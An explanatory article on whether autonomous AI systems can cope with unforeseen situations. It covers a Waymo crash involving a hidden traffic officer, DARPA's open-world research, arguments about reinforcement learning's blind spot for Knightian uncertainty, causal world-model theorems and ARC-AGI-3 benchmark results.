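# Can autonomous AI cope with the unexpected, and how soon will it have to?

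## What it means for an AI system to handle the unexpected

An autonomous system is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, software agents that repair code and robots that tidy kitchens. Such systems do well in the conditions their makers built and tested them for. Their performance is much less consistent when something happens that nobody foresaw, and informed people disagree about whether that will change and how soon it will need to.

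A crash on 8 May 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove up. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then came between the car and the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo described these events in recall filing 26E087000 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. AutoSpies, a car-news site, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* both repeat its account.

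A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA the same month probably concerns the same collision, though the public copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) omits the day. The crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph. Both cars needed a tow, and Waymo reported no injuries. Waymo wrote that an officer had directed the other car into the intersection, but did not mention any signal to its own car. It also recorded the crash as inside the car's operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, tools or tasks within which a system may act alone.

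It is less clear why the car moved off. AutoSpies and TecnoAndroid both infer that the software kept no record of the officer's signal once the officer was out of view. But the software may have kept the record and treated an empty intersection as permission to go, which would be a different fault and need a different repair. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo has said publicly only that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the order stood until the officer changed it.

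### The terms

A city street is an open-ended environment, meaning that nobody can list in advance every situation that could arise there. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine every legal position before the game begins. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* gives examples of unexpected situations from hand signals alone. The person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer's detour may lead onto a highway where the car is not allowed to drive. More broadly, Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, and that drivers work out among themselves how to proceed when the lights fail or a tree blocks the road.

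Novelty is a change in the environment that breaks an assumption the system's plan relied on. In the crash, the assumption was presumably that the car could tell from its current view whether the way was open. Novelty therefore depends on the system. Anyone who drives is familiar with traffic officers, and Waymo had evidently built its cars to obey them, since this one stopped. But the car lacked a workable plan for an officer it could no longer see.

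Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical images that show a new disease, each of which an ordinary classifier will assign to a disease it already has a label for. A shift does not always amount to novelty. A self-driving car trained only in dry weather may drive correctly through its first drizzle, because nothing in its plan depended on a dry road.

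The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. On any given trip, a robotaxi is unlikely to meet an officer's hand signal, a flooded lane or a school bus with its red lights flashing, yet Waymo has issued a recall over each of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the floods, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers the buses. If there were a thousand such kinds of situation and each occurred once in 100,000 trips, about one trip in a hundred would involve one of them.

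Risk is uncertainty to which someone can assign probabilities. A taxi company with records of millions of approaches to traffic lights can estimate how often a light changes in the last second. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a well-founded probability, because nobody knows all the possibilities. For example, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a street vehicle not yet invented will confuse a taxi's sensors in ten years.

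An event can move from one category to the other as people learn about it. Waymo can now simulate a hidden officer and count how often this happens. If nobody at the company had thought of the possibility before May, Waymo had no estimate of its frequency, however common it was.

### What coping requires

Coping with novelty takes five steps. The first three follow *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019). Its running example is an underwater vehicle that was built for shallow coastal water but strays into a region with strange currents, unfamiliar kelp and distorted sonar.

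1. The system detects that something has changed. Langley gives this job to a monitoring component, which compares observations with expectations, both for the surroundings and for the system's own behaviour. In the Waymo crash the thing to detect was the loss of sight of a person whose order was still in force.
2. It works out what has changed. If the underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause may be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and each calls for its own correction.
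3. It revises the plan, quickly and from little evidence. Langley wants the system to repair only the faulty part of its knowledge, since learning everything again after each change would take too long. For the car, a rule to wait until the officer reappeared would have done.
4. It keeps to the original goal and limits while it improvises. A taxi that escapes a blocked junction by driving along the pavement has revised its plan and may well reach its destination, and it has still failed.
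5. If all of this is impossible, it fails harmlessly. That is the purpose of a fallback, the preset action a system takes when it cannot tell what to do, such as stopping or asking a person.

The Waymo car was already stopped at the line, so the simplest fallback would have been to stay there, although stopping can be dangerous elsewhere, such as in a freeway lane. But a system has to detect a problem before it can fall back, and according to the published accounts, the car treated the situation as an ordinary clear intersection. An undetected change can therefore be more dangerous than one the system detects but cannot interpret, because in the second case it can at least stop.

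### Research on open worlds

Langley, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, published his scheme in November 2019. It challenged other researchers to build "radically autonomous" agents that respond by themselves to sudden, lasting changes their designers did not foresee. He argued that researchers had studied the necessary abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. The same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON, which ran until 2023. Ten teams designed agents and six evaluated them. The two groups were kept separate because designers who write their own tests cannot include a surprise they have not thought of. A symposium in 2022 included 22 papers on the subject, and in July 2025 Holder,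 Langley and two colleagues introduced a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on what the field now calls open-world AI. Under their definition, an agent must detect, characterise and accommodate novelty by itself, in real time and with limited experience. Current driverless fleets do not meet this definition, because their developers gather data from many cars, retrain the software and send out a new version.

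The requirement of limited experience is also why Langley did not consider reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, sufficient. It had produced impressive results in games, but only over millions of runs, which a vehicle at sea without a simulator cannot carry out.

SAIL-ON's evaluators worked mostly with games, among them *Angry Birds*, *Monopoly* and *Minecraft*, and with tasks such as image recognition. They changed something partway through a series of instances without telling the agent. By the end of the programme they sorted the changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate from chess. The board might gain columns, for instance, or rooks and bishops might swap starting positions. In another variant every piece moves forward one square every three turns. A second agent with no means of adapting, the Baseline, played through the same series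 for comparison, and the evaluators then computed two ratios:

- Novelty reaction performance = the adaptive agent's performance after the change ÷ the Baseline's performance before it.
- Performance task improvement = the adaptive agent's performance after the change ÷ the sum of both agents' performance after it.

If both agents win 80% of their games at first, and after the change the adaptive agent wins 60% and the Baseline 40%, the reaction performance is 60/80, or 0.75. The task improvement is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6, where 0.5 would mean that adapting gave no advantage. A plainer measure is the adaptation gap, the fall in success rate, in percentage points, when a task stays the same but its environment changes without warning. In this example, the gap is 20 points for the adaptive agent and 40 for the Baseline.

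The programme's findings complicate the list of steps. Holder and colleagues report that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that some agents withstood a change without adapting because their approach did not rely on whatever had changed. The design teams also developed ways for an agent to characterise a novelty, but these did not significantly improve its ability to adapt. So detection and diagnosis seem to be one way to cope with the unexpected, but not always a necessary one.

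It is unclear how far this carries over to a car at an intersection. SAIL-ON's agents met each change over a run of instances and could lose some games while they adjusted. Langley also assumes that changes are stable enough to learn from. In the Austin report, if it describes the same crash, the officer was briefly out of sight and the car had only one attempt. SAIL-ON's eight metrics cover detection and task performance, but none measures whether an agent stayed within its limits or failed safely.

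Langley suggested in 2019 that agents would recover more easily from new kinds of object than from changes in how things interact. Six years later, Holder and colleagues still saw no clear set of variables that determines how hard a task is, and added that difficulty depends heavily on the agent attempting it. A developer can therefore hardly rank the surprises a system will face by difficulty before it has faced them, which matters to anyone who hopes to certify a system in advance.

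### Three separate questions

People arguing about autonomous systems often conflate whether such a system can cope with novelty by itself, when systems will do so, and when their failure to do so will cause serious harm. These questions can have quite different answers.

Waymo began sending out a software update for hand signals in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed it on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. The update may well have made the cars better at dealing with hidden officers. But people at Waymo diagnosed the fault and changed the software, so the repair is not evidence that a car could have done either. Hogan expects progress to come this way, with each surprise solved as it arises, "recall by recall". If he is right, driverless taxis could become very safe without ever being radically autonomous in Langley's sense, and whether an AI system can be would remain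 an open scientific question.

Systems might also get steadily better at coping with the unexpected and still do serious harm in the meantime, because companies deploy them faster than they improve or give them more dangerous work. The collision in May seems to have damaged two cars, but the recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When one driver misreads an officer, the mistake is confined to that driver, whereas a fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it. Correlated failure occurs when many copies of one system fail at once because they share a weakness. The harm it does depends on how many copies are in use and what they control, neither of which is a measure of how well a single system adapts.

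There are three main views on whether and how AI systems will come to cope with the unexpected. The first is that machine learning leaves out the unknown, so more training of the same kind will not supply what is missing. Its proponents make this case formally in terms of Knightian uncertainty. The second is that broader training will be enough, because a system that has learned from sufficiently varied situations will also deal with new ones. The third, the engineering view, is that developers can contain surprises with narrow operating domains, fallbacks and human help, whether or not the system itself ever learns to cope. The argument for urgency is that the real world is chaotic enough that autonomous systems will keep encountering events nobody foresaw, and as they take on more consequential work, their failures may become serious before any of the three approaches can handle such events.

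## The view that machine learning leaves out the unknown

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest case for this view. They argue that machine learning neglects one part of general intelligence, the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee. This happens, they argue, because researchers state their problems in mathematics that leaves out such situations, then build systems that solve the problems as stated. They concentrate on reinforcement learning and compare it with biological evolution, which, without any mathematics, has produced animals that cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

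### What the mathematics assumes

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A, the set of actions open to the system.
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the system takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the reward, a number for how good that action was.
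- γ, the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and E the average over everything that could happen under P when the system follows π.

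The probabilities in P do not change over time, so the chance that a pedestrian steps off a particular kerb is the same on a taxi's last day of service as on its first. The set of states, S, is also fixed. If somebody invents a new kind of vehicle next year, S will contain no state for it, so P will assign it no probability.

The formula also has only one distribution, P. Developers estimate the average from training situations and then use the policy on the street, in effect assuming that the same situations occur there in the same proportions.

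Training often runs in episodes, each a self-contained attempt at the task. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which each episode has a maximum number of steps, after which the environment resets. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that can finish a task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. The wear has almost no effect within one episode, so training favours the faster method, but the wear adds up over the robot's working life.

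The discount factor, γ, limits how far ahead the system looks. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes. Developers can move γ closer to 1, but training then becomes noisier and slower. Some algorithms maximise average reward and need no discount, but they usually assume that the system can recover from any state, and so that no mistake is fatal.

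The objective also does not account for correlated failure. It averages over separate runs of a single agent, so it scores a fault that strands one car on each of a hundred days the same as one that strands a hundred cars in the same storm.

Some machine learning researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) criticise the Markov decision process, the search for one optimal policy, expected reward as the measure of success, and episodic test environments. Bowling includes his own poker program, DeepStack, among the systems built on these foundations. Bowling and Elelimy would instead let the environment depend on its entire history, which never repeats, and judge an agent by whether another policy would have done better in the situations the agent actually met.

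A defender of the standard mathematics could reply that S could be enormous. If a state described the whole world, including its inventors and legislators, then new vehicles and new laws would be ordinary transitions under a fixed P. But somebody would still have to write down that P, or build a simulator that samples from it, before a system could train on it. Lehman and colleagues make this complaint about the many extensions of the basic process. One extension, for example, lets the probabilities vary within ranges, but the researcher has to supply the ranges. The closed world therefore comes mostly from the people who fill in the formula. This claim is weaker than the one Lehman and colleagues sometimes make, that the formula excludes the unknown by definition, but it is enough for their argument.

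### Why harder training can make a system more brittle

Lehman and colleagues also claim that optimising hard for foreseen situations can make a system worse in unforeseen ones, because training removes whatever slightly hurts performance in the foreseen situations and helps only outside them. Similarly, an airline that planned only for normal conditions would save money by loading just enough fuel to reach the destination. They see the same mechanism in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders optimised against a model in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated.

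Suppose policy A scores 100 in every foreseen situation and 0 in every unforeseen one, while policy B scores 90 everywhere. If u is the share of situations that are unforeseen, A averages 100(1 − u) and B averages 90, so B is better once u exceeds 10%. But training and testing use only foreseen situations, so A scores higher in every comparison before release. The threshold also depends on how bad failure is. If A scores −1,000 in unforeseen situations instead of 0, B is better once u exceeds about 0.9%.

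The developer cannot work out u beforehand. Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of situation will occur, using a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 2,000 of a million recorded trips each involved a kind of situation seen on no other trip, about 0.2% of future trips should involve a kind not in the records. However, this works only if future trips come from the same distribution as past ones, which is the assumption in dispute.

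The example assumes a trade-off in which A gains its ten extra points by giving up performance on everything outside the foreseen set. Wider training might raise both scores, which would remove the dilemma. Lehman and colleagues explain how optimisation could cause brittleness, but report no experiment on how often it does.

### Fixed strategies under changed rules

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li measured how strategies that cannot adapt perform when a game's payoffs or rules change, in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (February 2026), a study with SAIL-ON funding. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. They took 30 strategies from a public library and played every pair against each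 other for 100 rounds, first with these payoffs and then with each of 20 altered sets. For two-player Texas Hold'em poker, they wrote ten strategies, made five rule changes and played 1,000 hands per pair.

Every score is a share, so the two players' scores add up to 1. The study measures robustness as a strategy's average score after a change, and impact as the average size of the shift in score across all pairings.

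In the prisoner's dilemma, 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% confidence level and one more at the 95% level. The players that always cooperate or always defect varied most, with averages from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Tit-for-Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, hardly varied. Reversing the order of the payoffs had a large effect, but multiplying them all by 100 had none. Of the five changes to poker, the two with the largest impact were having players swap hands before the showdown (about 0.09) and allowing them only to fold or bet everything after the first shared cards (about 0.07).

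In poker, the player with the highest average robustness chose its moves at random. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change does little to disrupt a strategy with no pattern. But they measure robustness by the score after a change, not by how far the score drops, and this player was already hard to beat. Under normal rules, one of the two most elaborate strategies kept only 24% of the cash against it. Scoring by shares also hides some failures, because a change that harms both players equally leaves each at 0.5.

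The study supports the modest point that success under one set of rules is a poor guide to success under another. Kejriwal and colleagues go further and conclude that even highly optimised strategies can be fragile. But their players used hand-written strategies, and nobody had trained one harder than another, so the results do not test whether optimisation causes brittleness.

### Can one always assign a probability?

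The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues quote his 1976 remark that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The underlying theory came from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules acts as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of subjective probabilities.

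This is a strong objection to the example of A and B. A manager has to release one of them. Choosing A means acting as if u were below 10%, and choosing B means acting as if it were above. The manager does not need to list the unforeseen situations, since "something not on our list" is an event that can have a probability.

Lehman and colleagues reply that some events cannot be conceived of beforehand. A cave-dweller with no concept of a computer had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics chip. A trained neural network will assign a probability to each action for any input, but no theory guarantees that these probabilities are sensible for inputs far from its training data. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to recognise edible mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. If it found an unknown species with measurements similar to those of edible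 ones, it would generalise from past cases and eat the mushroom, though the rational choice is probably to leave it alone.

Friedman's objection shows that a developer can always choose, and that ignorance does not justify leaving out u. But it does not give the estimate of u a sound basis. One engineer might put u at 2% and another at 20%, and no data from before release would show which was right. Developers also cannot learn how to build B by assigning a probability to "something else".

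A middle course is to reason from a range of probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both before every play. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and picks the second machine. By the same rule, a manager would release B whenever the top of the plausible range for u was above 10%. Mathematics can therefore represent one kind of Knightian uncertainty, but someone still has to supply the ranges. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), however, uses "ambiguity" for doubt about which of a known family of distributions applies, and distinguishes it from Knightian uncertainty.

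### What evolution does differently

Lehman and colleagues call standard practice in machine learning anticipate-and-train. Developers collect varied situations, add others they can imagine, train one policy on all of them and release it into a world that keeps changing. They call evolution's method diversify-and-filter. Organisms vary in a vast number of ways, and each species' adaptations create new conditions for its neighbours. Lineages that cannot cope die out, and this filtering has no time limit. Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns. Problems arrive one after another, so no lineage can practise on them beforehand.

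The main example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, spread quickly and clogged water intakes. But the example is drawn from the survivors, and species that died after the same journey are easy to overlook. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and still went extinct. Much of evolution's robustness belongs to life as a whole and depends on the deaths of countless individuals. A taxi company cannot select its cars that way on public roads. It would have to do so in simulation, where someone or something would again have to supply the unexpected events.

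The paper's proposals partly address this. One is to train many different solutions to the same ordinary task and discard those that fail on unusual cases kept out of training. Language models could generate the cases, though Lehman and colleagues concede that training on them directly would still be anticipate-and-train. Another proposal is to order training data by date, so that competing models are tested on data newer than what they were trained on. Lehman and colleagues also want more work on artificial life (simulated worlds in which creatures evolve and compete) and on programs that continually generate new problems to solve. They knew of no study that tested whether such worlds produce robustness to the unknown, and they acknowledge that the problem may be impossible to define formally.

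### Meta-learning, continual learning and large models

Lehman and colleagues argue that even meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly, leaves out the unknown because the researcher still chooses the range of tasks. After enough training, the system's best strategy is to identify which familiar type of task it faces and apply the solution it has already learned. The training objective does not reward the ability to learn unfamiliar types of task.

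Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that systems should go on learning after release wherever they still receive feedback on their success. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it from users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It came to make 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. This is good evidence for learning after release where feedback is quick and mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, but a car that misreads a hidden officer may crash before it can learn from the mistake.

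Large models are the hardest case for Lehman and colleagues' argument, because developers train them in the way the paper criticises, yet people use them successfully in many unplanned ways. They accept this, and argue that very broad data lets a model handle much of ordinary life by interpolating between things it has seen. They expect failures on tasks that the data barely covers, and doubt that reasoning alone will fix this, because a system can reason carefully while overlooking what it does not know.

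This makes their position hard to refute. If a model succeeds at a strange task, they can say the data covered it, and if it fails, they can say the task was truly new. They acknowledge that the failures of current models keep changing, and that measuring robustness to what nobody can anticipate seems almost paradoxical.

### LeCun and Chollet on what is missing

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, attributes the gap to what models learn from. He accepts that language models are useful for writing code, but argues that they lack lasting memory and any grounding in the physical world, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July. His alternative is a world model, which predicts how a situation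 will develop and what an action will lead to. The design learns abstract representations of a scene without trying to reconstruct every detail, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains. It might well generalise better than a language model, but if AMI Labs trained it on recorded video and then froze it, the objection to anticipate-and-train would still apply.

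François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how a system acquires new skills. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he says that existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning and that a general intelligence should not need task-specific human help. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working inside a hand-built program, scored 97.1% on a game environment known beforehand but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the human preparation did not carry over.

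A model trained mostly on text would meet Chollet's standard if it could master unfamiliar tasks efficiently by itself, because his argument does not require evolution or physical experience. He has also said that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would count as progress. The best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, on the standard set-up in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Lehman and colleagues could still answer that each environment in the test is a turn-based game with a goal to discover, so the test leaves out most of the ways a street can change.

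## The view that broader training will be enough

Some researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from results like these. They think coping with novelty is a general skill that a system can learn by practice. On this view, training has to teach a way of finding answers rather than the answer to each surprise. The method is roughly to try something, watch what happens, guess at the rules, plan, and revise the plan when it fails. A system that has done this in a million different settings should be able to do it in a new one that nobody foresaw.

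If this view is right, Lehman and colleagues overestimate how much the anticipate-and-train approach leaves out. Developers would still choose the training settings, but they would not have to foresee each surprise. The case for this view rests on four mechanisms: pretraining on the human record, practice in generated environments, inference from what has happened so far, and longer reasoning before acting.

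### Pretraining and generated environments

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large part of what people have written. This includes repair manuals, accident reports and long arguments about why a program crashed, so the model learns from many examples of people dealing with the unexpected. However, pretraining has not been enough by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, reports that models with pretraining alone still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 set of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

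The next step is to let the system act, in more environments than people could build by hand. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis at University College London, describes several ways of generating them. The designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as where the walls and monsters go, and a program fills them in differently each time. Samvelyan's MiniHack does this for the dungeon game *NetHack*. In a few lines, a designer can specify two rivers of lava, water or ice in random places, two random monsters, and trees on 5% of the floor. In one task the agent must cross lava, and the item that lets it cross might be a potion, a ring, a pair of boots, a frost horn or a wand.

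Random generation produces many levels that are trivial or impossible, and an agent learns little from either. A common remedy is to select levels by regret:

regret = the best achievable score on a level − the agent's score on it

Regret is the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's score. It is 0 when the agent achieves the best possible score, and also on an impossible level where nobody can score. If the agent scores 3 out of a possible 10, regret is 7, so the agent has a lot to learn from that level. Developers rarely know the best achievable score, so they have to estimate it. The training program keeps the levels with high regret and replays them, then searches for harder ones as the agent masters them.

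Samvelyan's MAESTRO extends this to two-player games, where a level may be hard only against a certain opponent. It keeps a population of opponents, each with its own store of high-regret levels, and trains the agent on the hardest pairs. He tried it on laser tag and car racing. During training, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and the tracks more sharp turns. He then tested the agents against agents trained with six other methods, on laser-tag levels designed by people and on Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in training. He repeated the training ten times for laser tag and five times for racing. He also set MAESTRO's agents against specialists trained directly on the test environment, on four laser-tag levels and three circuits. Samvelyan concludes that such a curriculum makes agents progressively more robust and general.

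The circuits were new to the agents, but the car, the physics and the aim of the race stayed the same. This is a fairly demanding distribution shift, but nothing like the rule changes in SAIL-ON.

In another experiment in the thesis, Samvelyan searched for situations in which TiZero, a leading football-playing program, did badly. He divided a simulated pitch into 160 cells and looked for failures with the ball in each one. In one case, TiZero shot into its own goal. In another, three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them and scored. Supporters of broad training would add such cases to the training set. This still requires anticipating failures, but a program now does most of that. Samvelyan trained a language model, Meta's Llama 2, on attacks that an automated search had found, and a second search succeeded much less often.

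### Inference and reasoning at the time of use

A developer who freezes a model after training does not thereby freeze its behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a single policy that chooses actions from the task and from the history of the interaction so far, and which should earn a high average reward even in environments it has not seen. Because the history grows with every step, the policy can behave differently at step 50 than at step 1 without any change to the network. In principle it can work out which environment it is in by Bayes' rule:

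P(environment | history) ∝ P(history | environment) × P(environment)

One example is Langley's underwater vehicle, which keeps veering to the right. Suppose that 80% of such cases in training came from a cross current and 20% from a misaligned propeller. If the vehicle turns round, a current will push it to its left, but a misaligned propeller will still pull it to the right. Suppose it veers right again, and that the probability of this is 5% with a current and 95% with a misaligned propeller. The probability that the propeller is at fault then rises from 20% to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%. Training across many environments rewards a network for behaving roughly as if it had made this calculation, even if it never does so explicitly.

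Lehman and colleagues dismiss this process as recognising a familiar type of task. The best reply is that environments have parts, and an agent that has learned the parts does not need to have met every combination of them. For example, 20 game mechanics can be combined three at a time in 1,140 ways. Most surprises in ordinary life are probably new combinations of familiar things. In the Austin crash, the combination of a traffic officer and a large obstruction caused trouble, although each is familiar on its own. The reply fails when the surprise is a mechanic the agent has not learned.

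Longer reasoning gives the system time to compare explanations and check a plan before it acts. ARC Prize credits reasoning at the time of use with the first real progress on ARC-AGI-1, by OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. But in the spring of 2026 it still thought that AI reasoning worked only where the underlying model knew the subject well and training had provided an exact check on answers. It argued that human reasoning has no such limit. The ARC-AGI-3 results since then partly test that opinion.

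### What the theorems require of a robust agent

Two theorems give this view some support. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that robustly solves a decision task must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its training or architecture. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

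A program that decides whether to send extra taxis to a stadium might be trained on data in which heavy traffic nearby goes with a large crowd. If it has learned only that correlation, it will send taxis to an empty stadium when roadworks block the same streets on an evening with no match. It would avoid this mistake if it had learned that crowds cause traffic and that roadworks can too.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

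- The agent's decision does not change the things that determine how good the decision was. Sending taxis does not alter the size of the crowd.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single choice is right under every shift.
- The agent chooses the best action, or close to it, under a very wide set of shifts, which includes interventions on each relevant variable and mixtures of them.

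The conclusion is that the agent's choices across the shifts determine the causal structure and the probabilities. The proof mixes two shifts in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. Each of these switching points constrains the probabilities, and enough of them determine the whole model. An agent that is only close to optimal yields an approximate model.

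Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved to tasks where actions do change the environment. They assume a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume the agent reaches goals of up to n steps almost as reliably as the best possible agent. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy contains an approximate model of the transition probabilities, and anyone who can set the agent goals can extract that model.

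Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds with an unknown probability. For its next 100 attempts, the robot can choose one of two goals: the grip holds more than k times, or it holds at most k times. The choice is repeated for different values of k. If the robot switches from the first goal to the second at about k = 70, it is behaving as if the probability were about 0.7. This estimate becomes more accurate as the goals cover more attempts and as the robot gets closer to optimal. An agent that only pursues immediate goals need not contain a model of such probabilities.

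Both theorems assume a robust agent and derive what it must have learned. Neither shows that broad training will produce such an agent. They do imply that if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no amount of optimising on those data alone can guarantee robustness to all the shifts. They also help explain why varied environments might be useful, since each variation is a kind of intervention from which an agent can learn what causes what.

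The 2024 and 2025 theorems offer little against the Knightian objection. The 2024 theorem applies to shifts in a given set of variables, so it does not cover a vehicle that nobody has invented yet. It also assumes that the agent responds appropriately to each shift, without explaining how the agent learns which shift has occurred. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed probabilities and a way back from every state, two of the assumptions that Lehman and colleagues criticise.

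### ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence for the view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the aim, so it has to work out what the keys do, which objects matter and how to win. It then has to use what it has learned in later levels, which add new mechanics.

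The designers allowed only basic notions such as objects, simple geometry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program could solve both in half the combined length of two separate programs or less. ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. The scores it reports for commercial models come from 55 of the hidden games.

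A player's score on a level is the square of a ratio, the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, with a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each one. It says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

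ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that those two models did not beat the best score from March. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the 55 hidden games. The harness is the software that passes each frame to the model, returns the model's actions to the game and controls what the model can remember.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
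| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March scores may exaggerate how badly models adapted, because part of the difficulty may have been visual. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. But the text versions were not exact copies, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. ARC Prize also argues that models could read the frames, citing Opus 4.6's success with a hand-built program.

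Scores on these games have had little room to rise since 3 September, but researchers have continued to work with the public ones. *Schema* (2026), for example, has a system write programs that describe an unknown game, and *VISTA* (2026) gives models a visual harness. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of general progress, because designers can see those games and tailor a system to them.

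### Why Astra has two scores

The two harnesses presented the same games but kept different information for the model. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation when it became too long.

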